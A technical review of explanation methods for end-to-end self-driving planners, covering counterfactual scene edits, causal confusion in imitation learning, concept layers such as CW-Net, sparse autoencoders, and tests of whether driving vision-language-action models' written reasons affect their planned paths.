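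However, the model under study was a classifier that looked at a single image and chose between moving forward and stopping or slowing down. It could not drive. A planner outputs a path, which has no obvious opposite, so someone would first have to define what counts as a different decision. STEEX changed the decision in more than 99.5% of cases, but this success rate measures only how reliably the search finds some change that works, and it would be just as high if the changes were noise.

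*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed the fixed layout. Its generator builds a scene from 40 blobs, most of which correspond to an object or a piece of the surroundings. Five numbers give each blob's position, size, shape and angle, and a separate code gives its appearance, so the search can move, add or restyle a single car. The search penalises the sum of the absolute changes, which encourages it to alter only a few blobs. OCTET, too, explained classifiers, which predicted whether the car could go forward, stop, turn left or turn right. It also worked on a network that marks the driveable part of the road, a typical perception component of a modular car. That network marked a lane as driveable when it was behind a broken white line, but not when it was behind a double yellow line.

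Zemni and colleagues also tested whether the images helped people. They deliberately trained a flawed "turn right" classifier whose decision could be influenced by a car on the left side of the road. Twenty people saw scenes, the classifier's decisions and OCTET's counterfactuals. Another 20 saw only the scenes and decisions. Both groups then had to predict the classifier's output on new scenes and describe what they understood about it.

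| | With counterfactuals | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions | 70% | 52.5% |
| Mentioned the left side | 65% | 0% |

This is good evidence that counterfactuals can reveal a flaw that people would otherwise miss, and few explanation methods for driving have similar evidence. But the test was small, and it compared counterfactuals with no explanation, not with heat maps. A third of the people who saw the counterfactuals still missed the flaw. The four researchers who wrote the Zablocki survey, which is favorable to counterfactuals, also helped to develop both STEEX and OCTET at Valeo.

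*SAFE*, from 2023, combines the two families of methods by using a heat map to steer the generator towards the regions that seem to matter most. A poor heat map could send the search to the wrong part of the image, but anyone with access to the model can easily check the result by running the model on the edited scene.

### Removing objects from a planner's input

An engineer who already suspects a cause doesn't need a search, and can simply remove the suspected object and measure how far the path moves, as Guo and colleagues did with SparseDrive. (Researchers use the same intervention test on models that give their reasons in words.)

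Changing the scene is easiest when the model's input is a drawing. ChauffeurNet plans from a top-down picture of the road in which other vehicles are plain boxes, so its developers could erase a box and see how the plan changed. They did not have to invent scenery to fill the gap, because empty road in such a drawing is blank.

Removing an object from a camera image leaves a hole that has to be filled. Zablocki and colleagues describe a method by Li and others that removes each object from a video in turn, fills the hole and uses a network to predict whether the driver would now stop or go. The object whose removal raises the "go" score most is the "risk object". This gives a sensible answer when a single pedestrian is in the way. With two pedestrians, the method can have the same problem as masking one region at a time, but it would still label one object the risk object.

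By 2026, researchers were editing the photographs fed to complete planners. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a detector to list the objects in the front camera image, a vision-language model to propose at most one change from a fixed list, and an image editor to make it. The planner then runs again on the edited image, with its other inputs, such as the car's past motion, unchanged.

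The largest such test had worrying results. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six publicly released planners, three of them VLAs, on 246 recorded Singapore scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path. Each scene had two edited versions, one without the pedestrian and one relit to look like night. An independent detector found the pedestrian in every original image, in 8.5% of the images after removal and in 89.9% after the lighting change. The filler used to cover the pedestrian explains little of the result, because pasting the same kind of filler onto empty road produced only 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian.

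In most of the recordings the car was standing still, so a plan that ignored the pedestrian could still be correct. The researchers therefore replayed the scenes but told the planners that the car was moving at 4 or 8 metres per second. They selected the 787 cases where the plan made with the pedestrian removed from the image would have come within a metre of the pedestrian's actual path. With the pedestrian back in the image, a planner should keep away. The plan moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of distance from the pedestrian in only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9%). For every planner, the median change in distance was 3 centimetres or less.

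The test itself may explain some of this. A planner that takes in several past frames gets images from a stationary car along with a speed of 8 metres per second, a combination it would never meet on the road. But the rate was the same at the recorded speeds, where the planners avoided the pedestrian in one case out of 53. The planners also never controlled a car. They produced one plan covering 2.5 seconds, whereas a planner driving a car would keep replanning as the pedestrian got closer. One of the six, SimLingo, had trained only in simulation.

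For every planner, changing the lighting moved the plans further on average than removing the pedestrian did. Yang, Huang and colleagues treat this as a fault because the lighting should not change the correct plan. That is debatable, since careful people do drive differently at night. The smaller effect of removing the pedestrian is harder to justify, but it does not identify the cause. A planner may have failed to detect her, or it may have detected her but based its plan on its own speed.

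None of these tests searches for the smallest change that would alter a planner's path. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (October 2026) comes closest, describing a way to search for behaviour by another road user that would make a particular planner crash. The method copies the planner's final planning stage and gives it the true positions of everything in the scene, so the search needs little computation and targets faults in planning rather than perception. Each planner improved most when it trained on the scenes generated against it, which suggests that the search had found weaknesses specific to that planner.

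### Two correct explanations for one stop

Suppose that a car stops whenever

0.6 × pedestrian + 0.5 × red light ≥ 1,

where each input is 1 if present and 0 if absent. With both present the total is 1.1, and the car stops. Without the pedestrian the total is 0.5, and without the red light it is 0.6, so in either case the car drives on. "It would have gone if the pedestrian had not been there" and "It would have gone if the light had been green" are both true, and both meet all three requirements.

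Both causes are necessary here, unlike in the earlier braking rule, so removing either one changes the decision. Zablocki and colleagues warn that counterfactual explanations of the same situation can contradict each other. The explanations in this case are compatible, but they seem to conflict because each names a single cause and a reader may assume there was no other.

The requirement that the change be small does not settle the matter, since the answer depends on how one measures "small". If the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, as they do inside a network, the search gives these results:

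| What the search keeps small | Change that lets the car go |
| --- | --- |
| Straight-line distance | Pedestrian about 10% fainter and light about 8% less red |
| Sum of the absolute changes | Pedestrian about 17% fainter |
| Number of objects removed | Either one |
| Number of pixels changed | Whichever looks smaller, often the light |

The first row reduces everything slightly, which resembles adversarial noise. STEEX uses the square of the first row's distance, which may partly explain why it changed the traffic light and the brake lights together. OCTET uses the measure in the second row.

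A company that has to provide only one explanation could choose the measure that gives the most convenient answer. After a crash, it may matter a great deal whether the cause given was the pedestrian or the light. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which works for a loan decision with three or four inputs. But Jacob and colleagues point out that a full list for a street scene would leave users to work out which of a very large number of changes were relevant.

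An edited scene can be more informative than the sentence that summarises it. In one scene, the light is green and the car drives on even though the pedestrian is still there, yet the summary, "It stopped for the red light", sounds reassuring. In the other, the car runs a red light. Both scenes show that the car's rule is dangerous, which readers would not guess from the two summaries.

### Changing one thing without changing the rest

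When a light turns red at a real junction, cars stop and people begin to cross. If an edit changes only the light, the new scene shows traffic driving through a red light. The edit lacks what Zablocki and colleagues call coherence, which means that a change to one part of the scene should also bring the changes that would normally follow. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left this property out and treated the inputs as independent, because an accurate model of how the inputs affect each other is hard to build and harder to explain to the public.

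However, coherent changes make it harder to identify the cause of a decision. If the light turns red, the traffic stops and the planner brakes, an engineer can't tell whether it braked for the light or the traffic. Changing only the light would separate the two, but the planner may respond oddly to a scene unlike any in its training data. An engineer who wants to know what the network responds to probably wants the isolated change, as long as the scene doesn't look too strange. Someone who asks what would have happened on the road that day needs the coherent change.

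World models, which predict how a scene will develop, may eventually be able to change scenes coherently. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) lists several whose developers claim this ability, including one that Waymo has used to replay a recorded drive along a different route. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safe scene, identifies the road user whose behaviour matters most, reduces that road user's safety margin and lets the others react. It is meant to create dangerous test scenes, not to explain decisions. If a world model predicts the reactions, the explanation also depends on the accuracy of that model, which is usually another neural network.

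An edited scene also has no record of the right action, because no human ever drove through it. Engineers can test whether the planner's output changes without knowing the right action, but they need it to judge whether the output *should* have changed or to use the scene for training. Zablocki and colleagues doubt that people could easily supply it, since they would have to imagine what they would have done in a situation that never occurred.

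Researchers get around this with assumptions. Li and others took scenes in which the driver kept going, removed random objects, and trained their network on the assumption that the driver would still have kept going. That assumption is usually safe, but it can fail if the removed object is a road worker waving cars past a red light. Yang, Huang and colleagues used the pedestrian's recorded movements to calculate which plans would have come too close. This method can identify a collision, but not whether a careful driver would have slowed near the parked van.

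### Following a by-product of braking

Causal confusion occurs when a model that imitates human drivers learns to respond to something that accompanies their actions instead of to what caused them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera view that includes both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Although braking causes the light to come on, the light is also an excellent predictor of braking.

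If a recording of 1,000 frames contains ten stops of ten frames each, and the brake light lags one frame behind the brake pedal, a model that brakes whenever the light is on will be wrong on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it. That is 20 mistakes, or 98% accuracy. But when this model drives by itself, the light is off at the start, so the model never brakes and the light never comes on.

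De Haan and colleagues used the dashboard light only as an illustration. Their experiments used two simple control tasks and three Atari video games. They gave one version of each model an extra input that revealed the previous action, such as a small number in the corner of the game screen. Both versions imitated the recordings almost perfectly, but those with the extra input needed far more examples to perform well, or never did. In Pong, the model with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better on unseen recordings but played worse.

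For driving, they point to results by Wang and others from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One model received the car's recent path and the other did not:

| | With recent path | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the pattern is the same as in Pong, with low error on recordings and poor performance in use. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the typical symptom. A manufacturer that tested only on recordings would choose the worse model.

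To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs. They then let it act with different subsets and kept the one that earned the highest rewards. On the two control tasks, this method found the true causes after a few dozen attempts. But testing subsets on a public road would mean letting a car drive with the wrong inputs. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) also points out that these environments were simplified and that de Haan's team had added the misleading input.

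*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still calls the problem a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. One well-known form is inertia, in which a model that receives the car's speed as an input learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Researchers disagree about whether confusion over causes explains these failures. Some attribute them instead to the model's own mistakes, which take it into situations missing from the recordings of human drivers. Asking a human expert what to do in those situations is a general remedy, but an expensive one. Otherwise, each form of the problem has needed its own fix.

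A counterfactual can quickly show that the dashboard model brakes because of the light. In a frame where it is braking with a pedestrian ahead, the model stops braking if the light is switched off, but keeps braking if only the pedestrian is removed. Editing the image would not reveal inertia as easily, because the misleading input is the speed reading. An engineer would have to change the speed and leave the image alone.

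Even then, the counterfactual shows only what the model depends on. To establish that the light is a by-product rather than a good reason to brake, someone has to know what the human driver was responding to. That is obvious for a dashboard light but less obvious for the gleams on the building fronts, since a red gleam may well be the reflection of a traffic light that the camera cannot see.

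## Does building the explanation into the model solve the problem?

Heat maps and edited scenes are post-hoc explanations. For a design-time explanation, engineers build the network so that people can read part of its calculation. They might feed it a map on which every car is already drawn, train it to report the objects it detects alongside its planned path, or force its decision through a layer of named concepts such as "pedestrian near kerb". In each case a neural network still does the rest of the calculation, so how much the design explains depends largely on which part is readable.

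### Drawing the scene before planning

A semantic input is made of parts that each mean something to a person, unlike pixels. For driving, the usual form is a bird's-eye map. In an early version described by Zablocki and colleagues, Caltagirone and others flattened the points from a laser scanner into a top-down picture in which each pixel covered a 10 cm square of ground. The picture showed where obstacles were, but not whether they were cars or pavements. ChauffeurNet, the planner whose developers could erase cars from its input, receives separate drawings for items such as lanes, speed limits, traffic lights and surrounding cars. Later systems put everything into one colour picture so that they can reuse networks already trained on ordinary photographs.

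With such an input, a heat map can score whole objects, LIME can hide a car instead of a patch, and an engineer looking for a counterfactual can move a pedestrian two metres. But a drawing is still made of pixels, so a search that can change them freely could find invisible noise. The engineer has to restrict the search to changes in objects.

The map shows only what the planner received, and another program, usually a neural network that works from the cameras, has to draw it. If that program misses the pedestrian at the junction, the map shows empty pavement, and keeping to 50 km/h is a sensible response. The planner is also limited to what its designers chose to draw. If the map has no symbol for where people are looking, the planner can't respond to a pedestrian staring at her phone. This restriction helps an engineer rule out a cause, but researchers wanted to escape such hand-picked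 intermediate results when they moved to end-to-end models. Even a correct map, with both the pedestrian and the van on it, doesn't show which of them made the planner slow the car.

### Reporting objects on the side

An auxiliary output is an extra prediction that a network learns to make alongside its path. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) writes the training loss for such a network as

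L = L_perception + β · L_planning,

where β sets how much errors in planning count. The network's early layers turn the camera images into a long list of numbers, and separate output stages, called heads, read the same list. One head may mark the other road users while another plans the path.

Zablocki and colleagues give several examples. A planner by Zeng and others reports the objects it has detected and their predicted movements. ChauffeurNet was trained on ten losses, some of which made its internal values encode which areas were road and where other objects would move. Sadat and others built a planner that predicts how likely each patch of ground is to contain a pedestrian, bicycle or vehicle at each future moment.

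These outputs would look convincing on a screen in the car. Suppose that the shared list contains two numbers, p for the pedestrian and v for the van, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and that the two heads compute

pedestrian shown on screen = p
speed = 50 − 20v

If the pedestrian and the van appear together in nearly all the recordings, both heads make few errors. The screen shows the pedestrian, the car slows to 30 km/h, and a passenger concludes that the car slowed for her. At a junction with a pedestrian and no van, the screen would still show the pedestrian, but the car would continue at 50 km/h. The loss does not penalise the planning head for ignoring p. Zablocki and colleagues warn that a network's internal values may contain information that the network does not use to make its decision.

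*AlignDrive* (2026) describes a planner that makes some predictions to choose its path and others only for training. When it drives, it forecasts how other road users will move and marks down any candidate path that would collide with a forecast. An engineer can learn something about a decision from these forecasts, because changing one can change which path the planner chooses. During training, the planner also predicts several extra sets of points along the route, but displaying these would not explain its decisions because it doesn't use them when it drives.

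A control experiment from October 2026 suggests how loose the connection can be. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained planners to match their internal values to those of a large, general-purpose vision network. As a control, they replaced the vision network with one full of random numbers. They tried this on TransFuser, a planner that also labels a top-down map of its surroundings:

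| TransFuser | Normal training | Matched to a random network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap of predicted and real vehicles on the map | 27.1% | 14.7% |
| Avoiding collisions that are its own fault | 97.1 | 96.8 |
| Overall driving score | 83.6 | 82.0 |

The map's accuracy for vehicles fell to about half, but the driving hardly changed. TransFuser probably avoided hitting other cars on this test without relying on the map that a person would see. Its internal values may still have contained the cars' positions in a form that the map head could no longer decode. Zhang and colleagues did not draw this conclusion about the map. They were investigating whether their gains came from the vision network's training.

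An engineer needs to know whether the model uses a readable output to reach its decision or only produces it alongside. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies planners such as UniAD, which arranges perception, prediction and mapping around the final plan, as end-to-end models even though they have readable stages. SparseDrive's planning stage uses the list of detected objects, so Guo and colleagues could delete an object and see the planned path change. Waymo's model passes both readable objects and learned codes between its parts, so an engineer who reads only the objects may miss what the codes contributed.

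Zeng's planner has one output that does determine the path. It scores how bad it would be for the car to be in each place at each moment, then follows whichever of many sampled paths has the lowest total score. A person can see from these scores which places and moments the planner rated as bad. But a neural network produces the scores too, so a high score beside the van could be due to the van or to the pedestrian next to it.

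### Forcing the decision through named concepts

A concept layer is meant to close the gap left by auxiliary outputs. The network first computes a score for each named concept in a list, and the final stage receives only those scores. Engineers can therefore run intervention tests without editing images. If "pedestrian near kerb" scores 0.9 and "parked van" scores 0.8, an engineer can set the first score to zero, rerun the final stage and see whether the car still slows.

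It works only if the scores mean what their labels say. Concept leakage occurs when a score carries information beyond its label. Suppose that "pedestrian near kerb" is the only concept at the junction, and that the final stage computes

speed = 50 − 400 × (score − 0.90).

During training, the network learns to score the concept "pedestrian near kerb" at 0.90 when a pedestrian is alone and 0.95 when there is also a van. Both scores are close to the correct value of 1. The car stays at 50 km/h when the score is 0.90 and slows to 30 km/h when it is 0.95. The display reads "pedestrian near kerb" both times, and the whole decision passes through that concept, but the car slows because of the van.

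Training encourages leakage because it rewards good driving, and the information the network uses to drive must pass through the layer. Ten yes-or-no concepts can distinguish 1,024 kinds of scene, while ten scores with two decimal places can distinguish more than 100 billion billion. An engineer can check for leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1 and seeing whether the car drives differently. In the example, both scores become 1 and the van's influence disappears. This check can wrongly flag a network that doesn't leak, because a score of 0.6 may legitimately express doubt, which rounding also removes. The engineer can also test whether the pedestrian score predicts the presence of the van in scenes that all contain a pedestrian.

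### The Concept-Wrapper Network

The most ambitious attempt to put a concept layer into a real car is the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), from MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, described it in a preprint, and *Nature* published the final article in September 2026. CW-Net fits around a planner that scores many candidate paths and follows the best one. In simplified form:

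z = f(scene, path)
c = g(z)
reward = h(c)

The function f is the original planner up to its last stage, frozen so that training doesn't change its weights. A concept classifier g turns the planner's internal values z into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A new reward layer h uses these scores to rate each possible path, and the car takes the path with the highest reward. The team trained the classifier on 130 million labelled examples and designed CW-Net to mimic the original planner's decisions, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026).

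The preprint gives driving scores within 1% of the original planner's. Its figures for the concepts are much worse:

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 54% | Share of all answers that were right |
| Precision | 23% | When the classifier reported a concept, how often it was there |
| Recall | 77% | When a concept was there, how often the classifier reported it |
| F1 | 0.31 | Precision and recall combined, from 0 to 1 |

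These figures are probably averages over concepts, since a single concept with that precision and recall would have an F1 of 0.35. If one concept had the first three figures, it would be present in about 16% of scenes, and the classifier would report it in 55% of all scenes. A classifier that always output "absent" would be right 84% of the time. The display shows probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, so a driver may be able to discount the weaker ones, but most reports of a concept were still false alarms.

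It is odd that a car can drive as well as before when its decisions depend on concepts that are wrong nearly half the time. Leakage would explain this, because the reward layer could be using small differences between scores that have little to do with their labels. There could also be a less worrying explanation, such as unreliable labels or a driving score that comes mostly from easy scenes where the concepts hardly matter.

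### What happened on the test track

Motional installed CW-Net in one of its robotaxis, with a safety driver at the wheel. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, says the team collected data on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. A person drove during the public-road recordings, according to The Rundown's newsletter article *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. CW-Net's self-driving tests therefore took place on a closed course and covered very few situations.

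One test involved parked cars. The team used a parallel version of CW-Net, in which the classifier reads the planner's internal values but the original planner still makes the decision. The concepts are therefore auxiliary outputs, with the weakness all such outputs have. Whatever the driver learned from them, the test can't support the claim that the concepts caused the car's behaviour.

In the second test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The team removed it, but the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no such vehicle was there, and Tomov concludes that the planner was "hallucinating" one because of its training data.

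This is the best of the three cases, since the display pointed away from an obvious but wrong explanation. But removing the cone tested only the driver's explanation, not the displayed one. At 23% precision, false reports are common, and this one could have come from the planner's internal values or from the classifier the team added. Either could have stopped the car, because CW-Net acts on the score. An engineer could test the displayed explanation by setting the stopped-vehicle score to zero and planning again. Running the original planner in the same place would show whether the fault existed before CW-Net was added.

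In the third test, the car stopped each time it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed that it was stopping for the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed low, and the driver became more careful. Later analysis showed that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the experimental planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner chose paths that would have led to a collision, and a rule-based emergency braking system stopped the car.

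A warning like this could save a life, and a passenger who only watched the car would have been reassured. It is less clear that the warning shows the classifier was working. Its F1 for cyclists in the preprint was 0.00, so we would expect a low score near any cyclist. The low score happened to be right here because the planner had no information about cyclists to pass on. The display would have looked the same if the planner had recognised cyclists perfectly well and the classifier had failed to learn the concept. The later analysis was needed to establish which of the two had failed.

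### How far the concepts explain the car

Kenny tells MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful", and Tomov uses the same phrase. They are right in one respect, because two candidate paths with the same concept scores get the same reward, whatever else the planner's internal values contain. Heat maps and auxiliary outputs don't guarantee this.

The guarantee covers only the step from concept scores to reward. Everything before that step is still a neural network, so if the "approaching stopped vehicle" score is high, CW-Net does not explain why. The cause could be a shadow, a parked van or the cone. A heat map of that score might help, but it would have the same problems as other heat maps.

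Steps after the reward also affect what the car does. *Lab2Car*, a program that Motional used in the road tests, converts a planner's rough path into one that is safe and comfortable for the car to follow. The emergency brake can then override everything. Tomov writes, "If the car brakes, it’s because a given concept triggered it", but the same article describes the cyclist test, in which no concept triggered the braking and the display explained a path that the car did not take.

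The explanations also apply only to the planner with CW-Net attached. The original planner had a different last stage and may have reached similar decisions for different reasons. This doesn't matter for a car that always drives with CW-Net. But a company that used CW-Net to diagnose a planner, then removed CW-Net before selling the car, would be relying on an explanation of a different system.

Seven of the nine people who wrote the preprint list Motional as an affiliation, and one of them, Laura Major, is now its chief executive. Tomov suggests that regulators may eventually require something like the method, so the company has an interest in it. But two of the road tests exposed embarrassing faults in Motional's planner, which Tomov describes as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". Motional would probably have picked other examples if it only wanted good publicity.

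### The online study

The preprint also reports an online study with 120 participants. The average score was 3.37 with explanations and 5.46 without them, a difference that favoured the explanations. The difference was 1.58 standard deviations, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth driving situation from the study because CW-Net's explanation of it was wrong. The wrong explanation still swayed participants. So the study measured how strongly explanations change people's minds, and that change counts as better understanding partly because the remaining explanations were right. The classifier often reports concepts that are not there, so the dropped case may be more typical of everyday use than its removal suggests.

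According to The Rundown, the *Nature* article reports different studies, one with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed 99 people and compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. The second is a better test, because any extra information might help people do better than none. In both studies, the concepts helped people predict what the car would do, including in surprising situations. Neither study measured whether a driver could take over in time, and The Rundown reports that the researchers acknowledge on their project page that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

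### Concepts that nobody chose in advance

CW-Net's designers had to write the list of concepts and label millions of scenes. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need such a list. It is a small network that rewrites another network's internal values as a combination of a few active units from a larger set. Researchers look at the scenes that activate each unit most strongly and name the units afterwards.

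In *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), Motzkus, who works at the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, and Bernhard inserted sparse autoencoders into two planners, GTRS and iPad, just before the stage that scores candidate paths. They found units for cars ahead, for intersections and for yellow markings at left turns. They do not expect every unit to have a clear meaning, and naming a unit after the examples that activate it most strongly can produce a name that is plausible but wrong.

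The most useful result is that a concept's activation doesn't show how it affected the decision. In one scene, the unit for left-turn markings was highly active because the car could have turned left, but it counted against the path the planner chose, which went straight on. Someone reading a list of active concepts would have seen "left turn" near the top and learned little about the decision. CW-Net's dashboard also displays activations, so a driver who sees a high score doesn't know how much weight the reward layer gave it.

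GTRS rates each path separately on criteria such as collisions, progress and traffic lights, so Motzkus and Bernhard could trace which concepts influenced each rating. The units for "car ahead" strengthened the collision ratings when the path was likely to end in a crash, as they should. But one of them also influenced the traffic-light rating. They suspect that GTRS learned to associate a close car ahead with traffic lights because the two often appear together in the recordings. If so, the planner might judge a red light less reliably on an empty road. A concept layer can help engineers find a faulty association like this, but it doesn't stop the model from learning one.

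They also removed iPad's rear camera and found that none of the units changed. A display that used that camera to draw the cars behind would have wrongly suggested that the planner took them into account.

Finally, they switched off units they had linked to mistakes, and the driving scores improved, including those for avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. This is stronger evidence than a convincing name for a unit, because it shows that the units influence decisions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* reports a similar result for another planner, where adjusting a single unit changed the planned path predictably.

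### Whether readable designs drive worse

Zablocki and colleagues warn that building explanations into a model risks making it drive worse, whereas post-hoc methods leave the driving alone. For auxiliary outputs the evidence mostly points the other way. In *PRIX* (2025), a planner that trained on planning alone scored 70.4 on a standard driving test, and adding auxiliary tasks one after another improved it. Xu and others labelled road scenes with the permitted actions and the reasons for them, and found that a network chose actions better when it also learned to predict the reasons. (It only chose between broad actions such as "stop" and "turn left".)

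Auxiliary tasks can improve driving only slightly, and the benefit may not last. TransFuser scored 83.6 with its auxiliary tasks and 82.6 without them. When Zhang and colleagues paired it with the best of five vision networks, it scored nearly the same with or without the tasks. They then built a planner with no auxiliary tasks, which scored 92.3, at least 1.9 points more than every recent method they compared it with. Engineers added auxiliary outputs largely because they improved driving. If a vision network can provide that improvement without any labels, a manufacturer will need some other reason to keep the readable outputs.

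Concept layers are more likely to cost something, because they discard whatever the concepts do not capture. Motzkus and Bernhard tried several sizes on GTRS. To measure readability, they checked how closely individual units tracked known quantities such as the car's speed:

| Units in the layer (active at once) | Match with known quantities | Driving score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 (16) | 0.71 | 0.485 |
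| 256 (64) | 0.85 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 (128) | 0.76 | 0.552 |

The middle layer was the most readable, but its driving score was 10% lower than the largest layer's, even though it reproduced slightly more of the variation in the planner's internal values (99.5% against 99.2%). The missing 0.5% evidently matters a great deal to driving, so an engineer can't assume that a layer which reproduces a network's internal values almost perfectly will drive like the network.

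CW-Net's loss of less than 1% is much smaller, but an average can hide a serious loss. If one scene in 1,000 contained a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, a planner that failed every such scene would lose only about 0.1% of its average score. Scores also vary widely between tests. One of the planners that Zhang and colleagues improved scored 91.9 on a test based on recorded drives and 28.6 in a simulator where other cars reacted to it and its mistakes could build up.

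In *Glass-Box Automated Driving* (2025), Bellone, Sell and Soe argue that a fully transparent driving model is probably impractical. They recommend a compromise that uses readable rules for high-level decisions and neural networks for perception, but they offer no measurements. Their design would also have the same problem as bird's-eye maps. Engineers could see exactly which rule made the car slow for the pedestrian, but if the camera network missed her, the rules would clearly and correctly explain why the car did not slow down without showing that she was there.

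## When a car gives its reasons in words, did those reasons move it?

A written reason can refer to anything in the scene, whereas CW-Net can display only concepts that engineers chose in advance. Written reasons are also the easiest explanations to understand. But a network can learn to write convincing reasons without using them to drive.

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X, the first large collection of written reasons for driving decisions. Annotators watched nearly 7,000 videos of people driving and wrote down what the car did and why for each manoeuvre. They had only the videos and could not ask the drivers anything. If a driver slowed because she had missed her turning, an annotator might well have written that she slowed for a pedestrian at the kerb. A network trained on these sentences learns to write reasons that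 an onlooker would find sensible.

Kim and colleagues distinguished explanations based on a network's internal state from rationalisations. They aimed for the first kind by making the text generator attend to the same parts of the image as the driving network. But this only links the text to an attention map, which is weak evidence of what the driving network used.

Researchers usually grade such text with scores such as BLEU, which count the words and short phrases it shares with a human's sentence. If the car in the junction example slowed for the van, but the annotator wrote "because a pedestrian is near the kerb", a network that produces the annotator's sentence gets the top score. The true reason, "because a van is near the kerb", matches only six of the seven words and scores lower.

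A driving VLA generates its text before its path, unlike the separate captioning networks of that time, so the text could influence the driving.

### How the words reach the path planner

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe the process in two steps:

reasoning c ~ p(c | x)
path a ~ p(a | c, x)

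Here x is everything the model receives, including the camera images, the car's recent motion and any instructions. The symbol "~" means that the model samples its output from the probabilities on the right. The path can depend on the reasoning, but the second step also includes x, so the planner can get its information directly from the cameras.

Training may not settle which of the two it uses. Suppose that a planner computes

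speed = 50 − 20 × [w × text + (1 − w) × image],

where "text" is 1 if the reasoning mentions a pedestrian and "image" is 1 if the cameras show one. If the text mentions a pedestrian exactly when one is visible, the speed is 30 km/h with a pedestrian and 50 without, whatever the value of w. At w = 1 the text decides everything, and at w = 0 it is decoration. An engineer can find w only by changing the text and leaving the image alone, or the reverse.

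Three designs that researchers have tested this way each connect the text to the car's path differently. AutoVLA represents short movements of the car as tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. It generates the movement tokens after the words in the same sequence, and computes each token from all the earlier ones.

In Alpamayo, a family of models from NVIDIA, a language model writes a single sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". A second network then refines random numbers into a path, and it can draw on the image features and on the internal values that the language model computed for the sentence.

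ORION answers three rounds of questions, describing the scene, listing the important objects and recommending an action. It then condenses the result into a list of numbers called a planning token, which the planner receives instead of the words.

NVIDIA also tried to improve the reasons that its models learn from. *Alpamayo-R1* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier datasets for including remarks with no direct bearing on the car's behaviour, and even causes that had not yet occurred when the model had to decide. Its own dataset ties each reason to one of a fixed set of driving decisions and includes only the factors behind that decision. These labels are better than onlookers' general remarks. But a label can only describe why slowing was sensible, and a network can learn to write that reason while its planner relies on the cameras instead.

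### Editing the reasons

Manalu and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST, tested AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo. They let each model write its reasoning, changed the text in one of five ways, and had the model plan again with the same images and the same random numbers:

- Delete: remove the text.
- Filler: replace it with meaningless tokens of the same length.
- Swap: insert the decision from another scene.
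- Rewrite: have a language model change the decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right.
- Negate: use a fixed template to reverse the decision, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to driving on because the road is clear.

They measured the effect as displacement, the distance between matching points on two paths. If three pairs of points lie 0, 1 and 2 metres apart, the average displacement is 1 metre and the final displacement is 2 metres. Researchers normally use these measures to compare a planned path with a human driver's. Here both paths came from the same model, so a larger displacement means the edit had more influence, not that the car drove worse.

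A model may also react to a mere change of wording. The researchers therefore gave each model a paraphrase that kept the original meaning, and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = displacement after the edit − displacement after the paraphrase

If a rewritten decision moves the path by 0.8 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.5 metres. As a yardstick, they also blanked the camera images and measured how far the path moved. The results, as average displacement in metres, come from 799 scenes in the DriveLM dataset and 349 in NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV:

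| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Cameras blanked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
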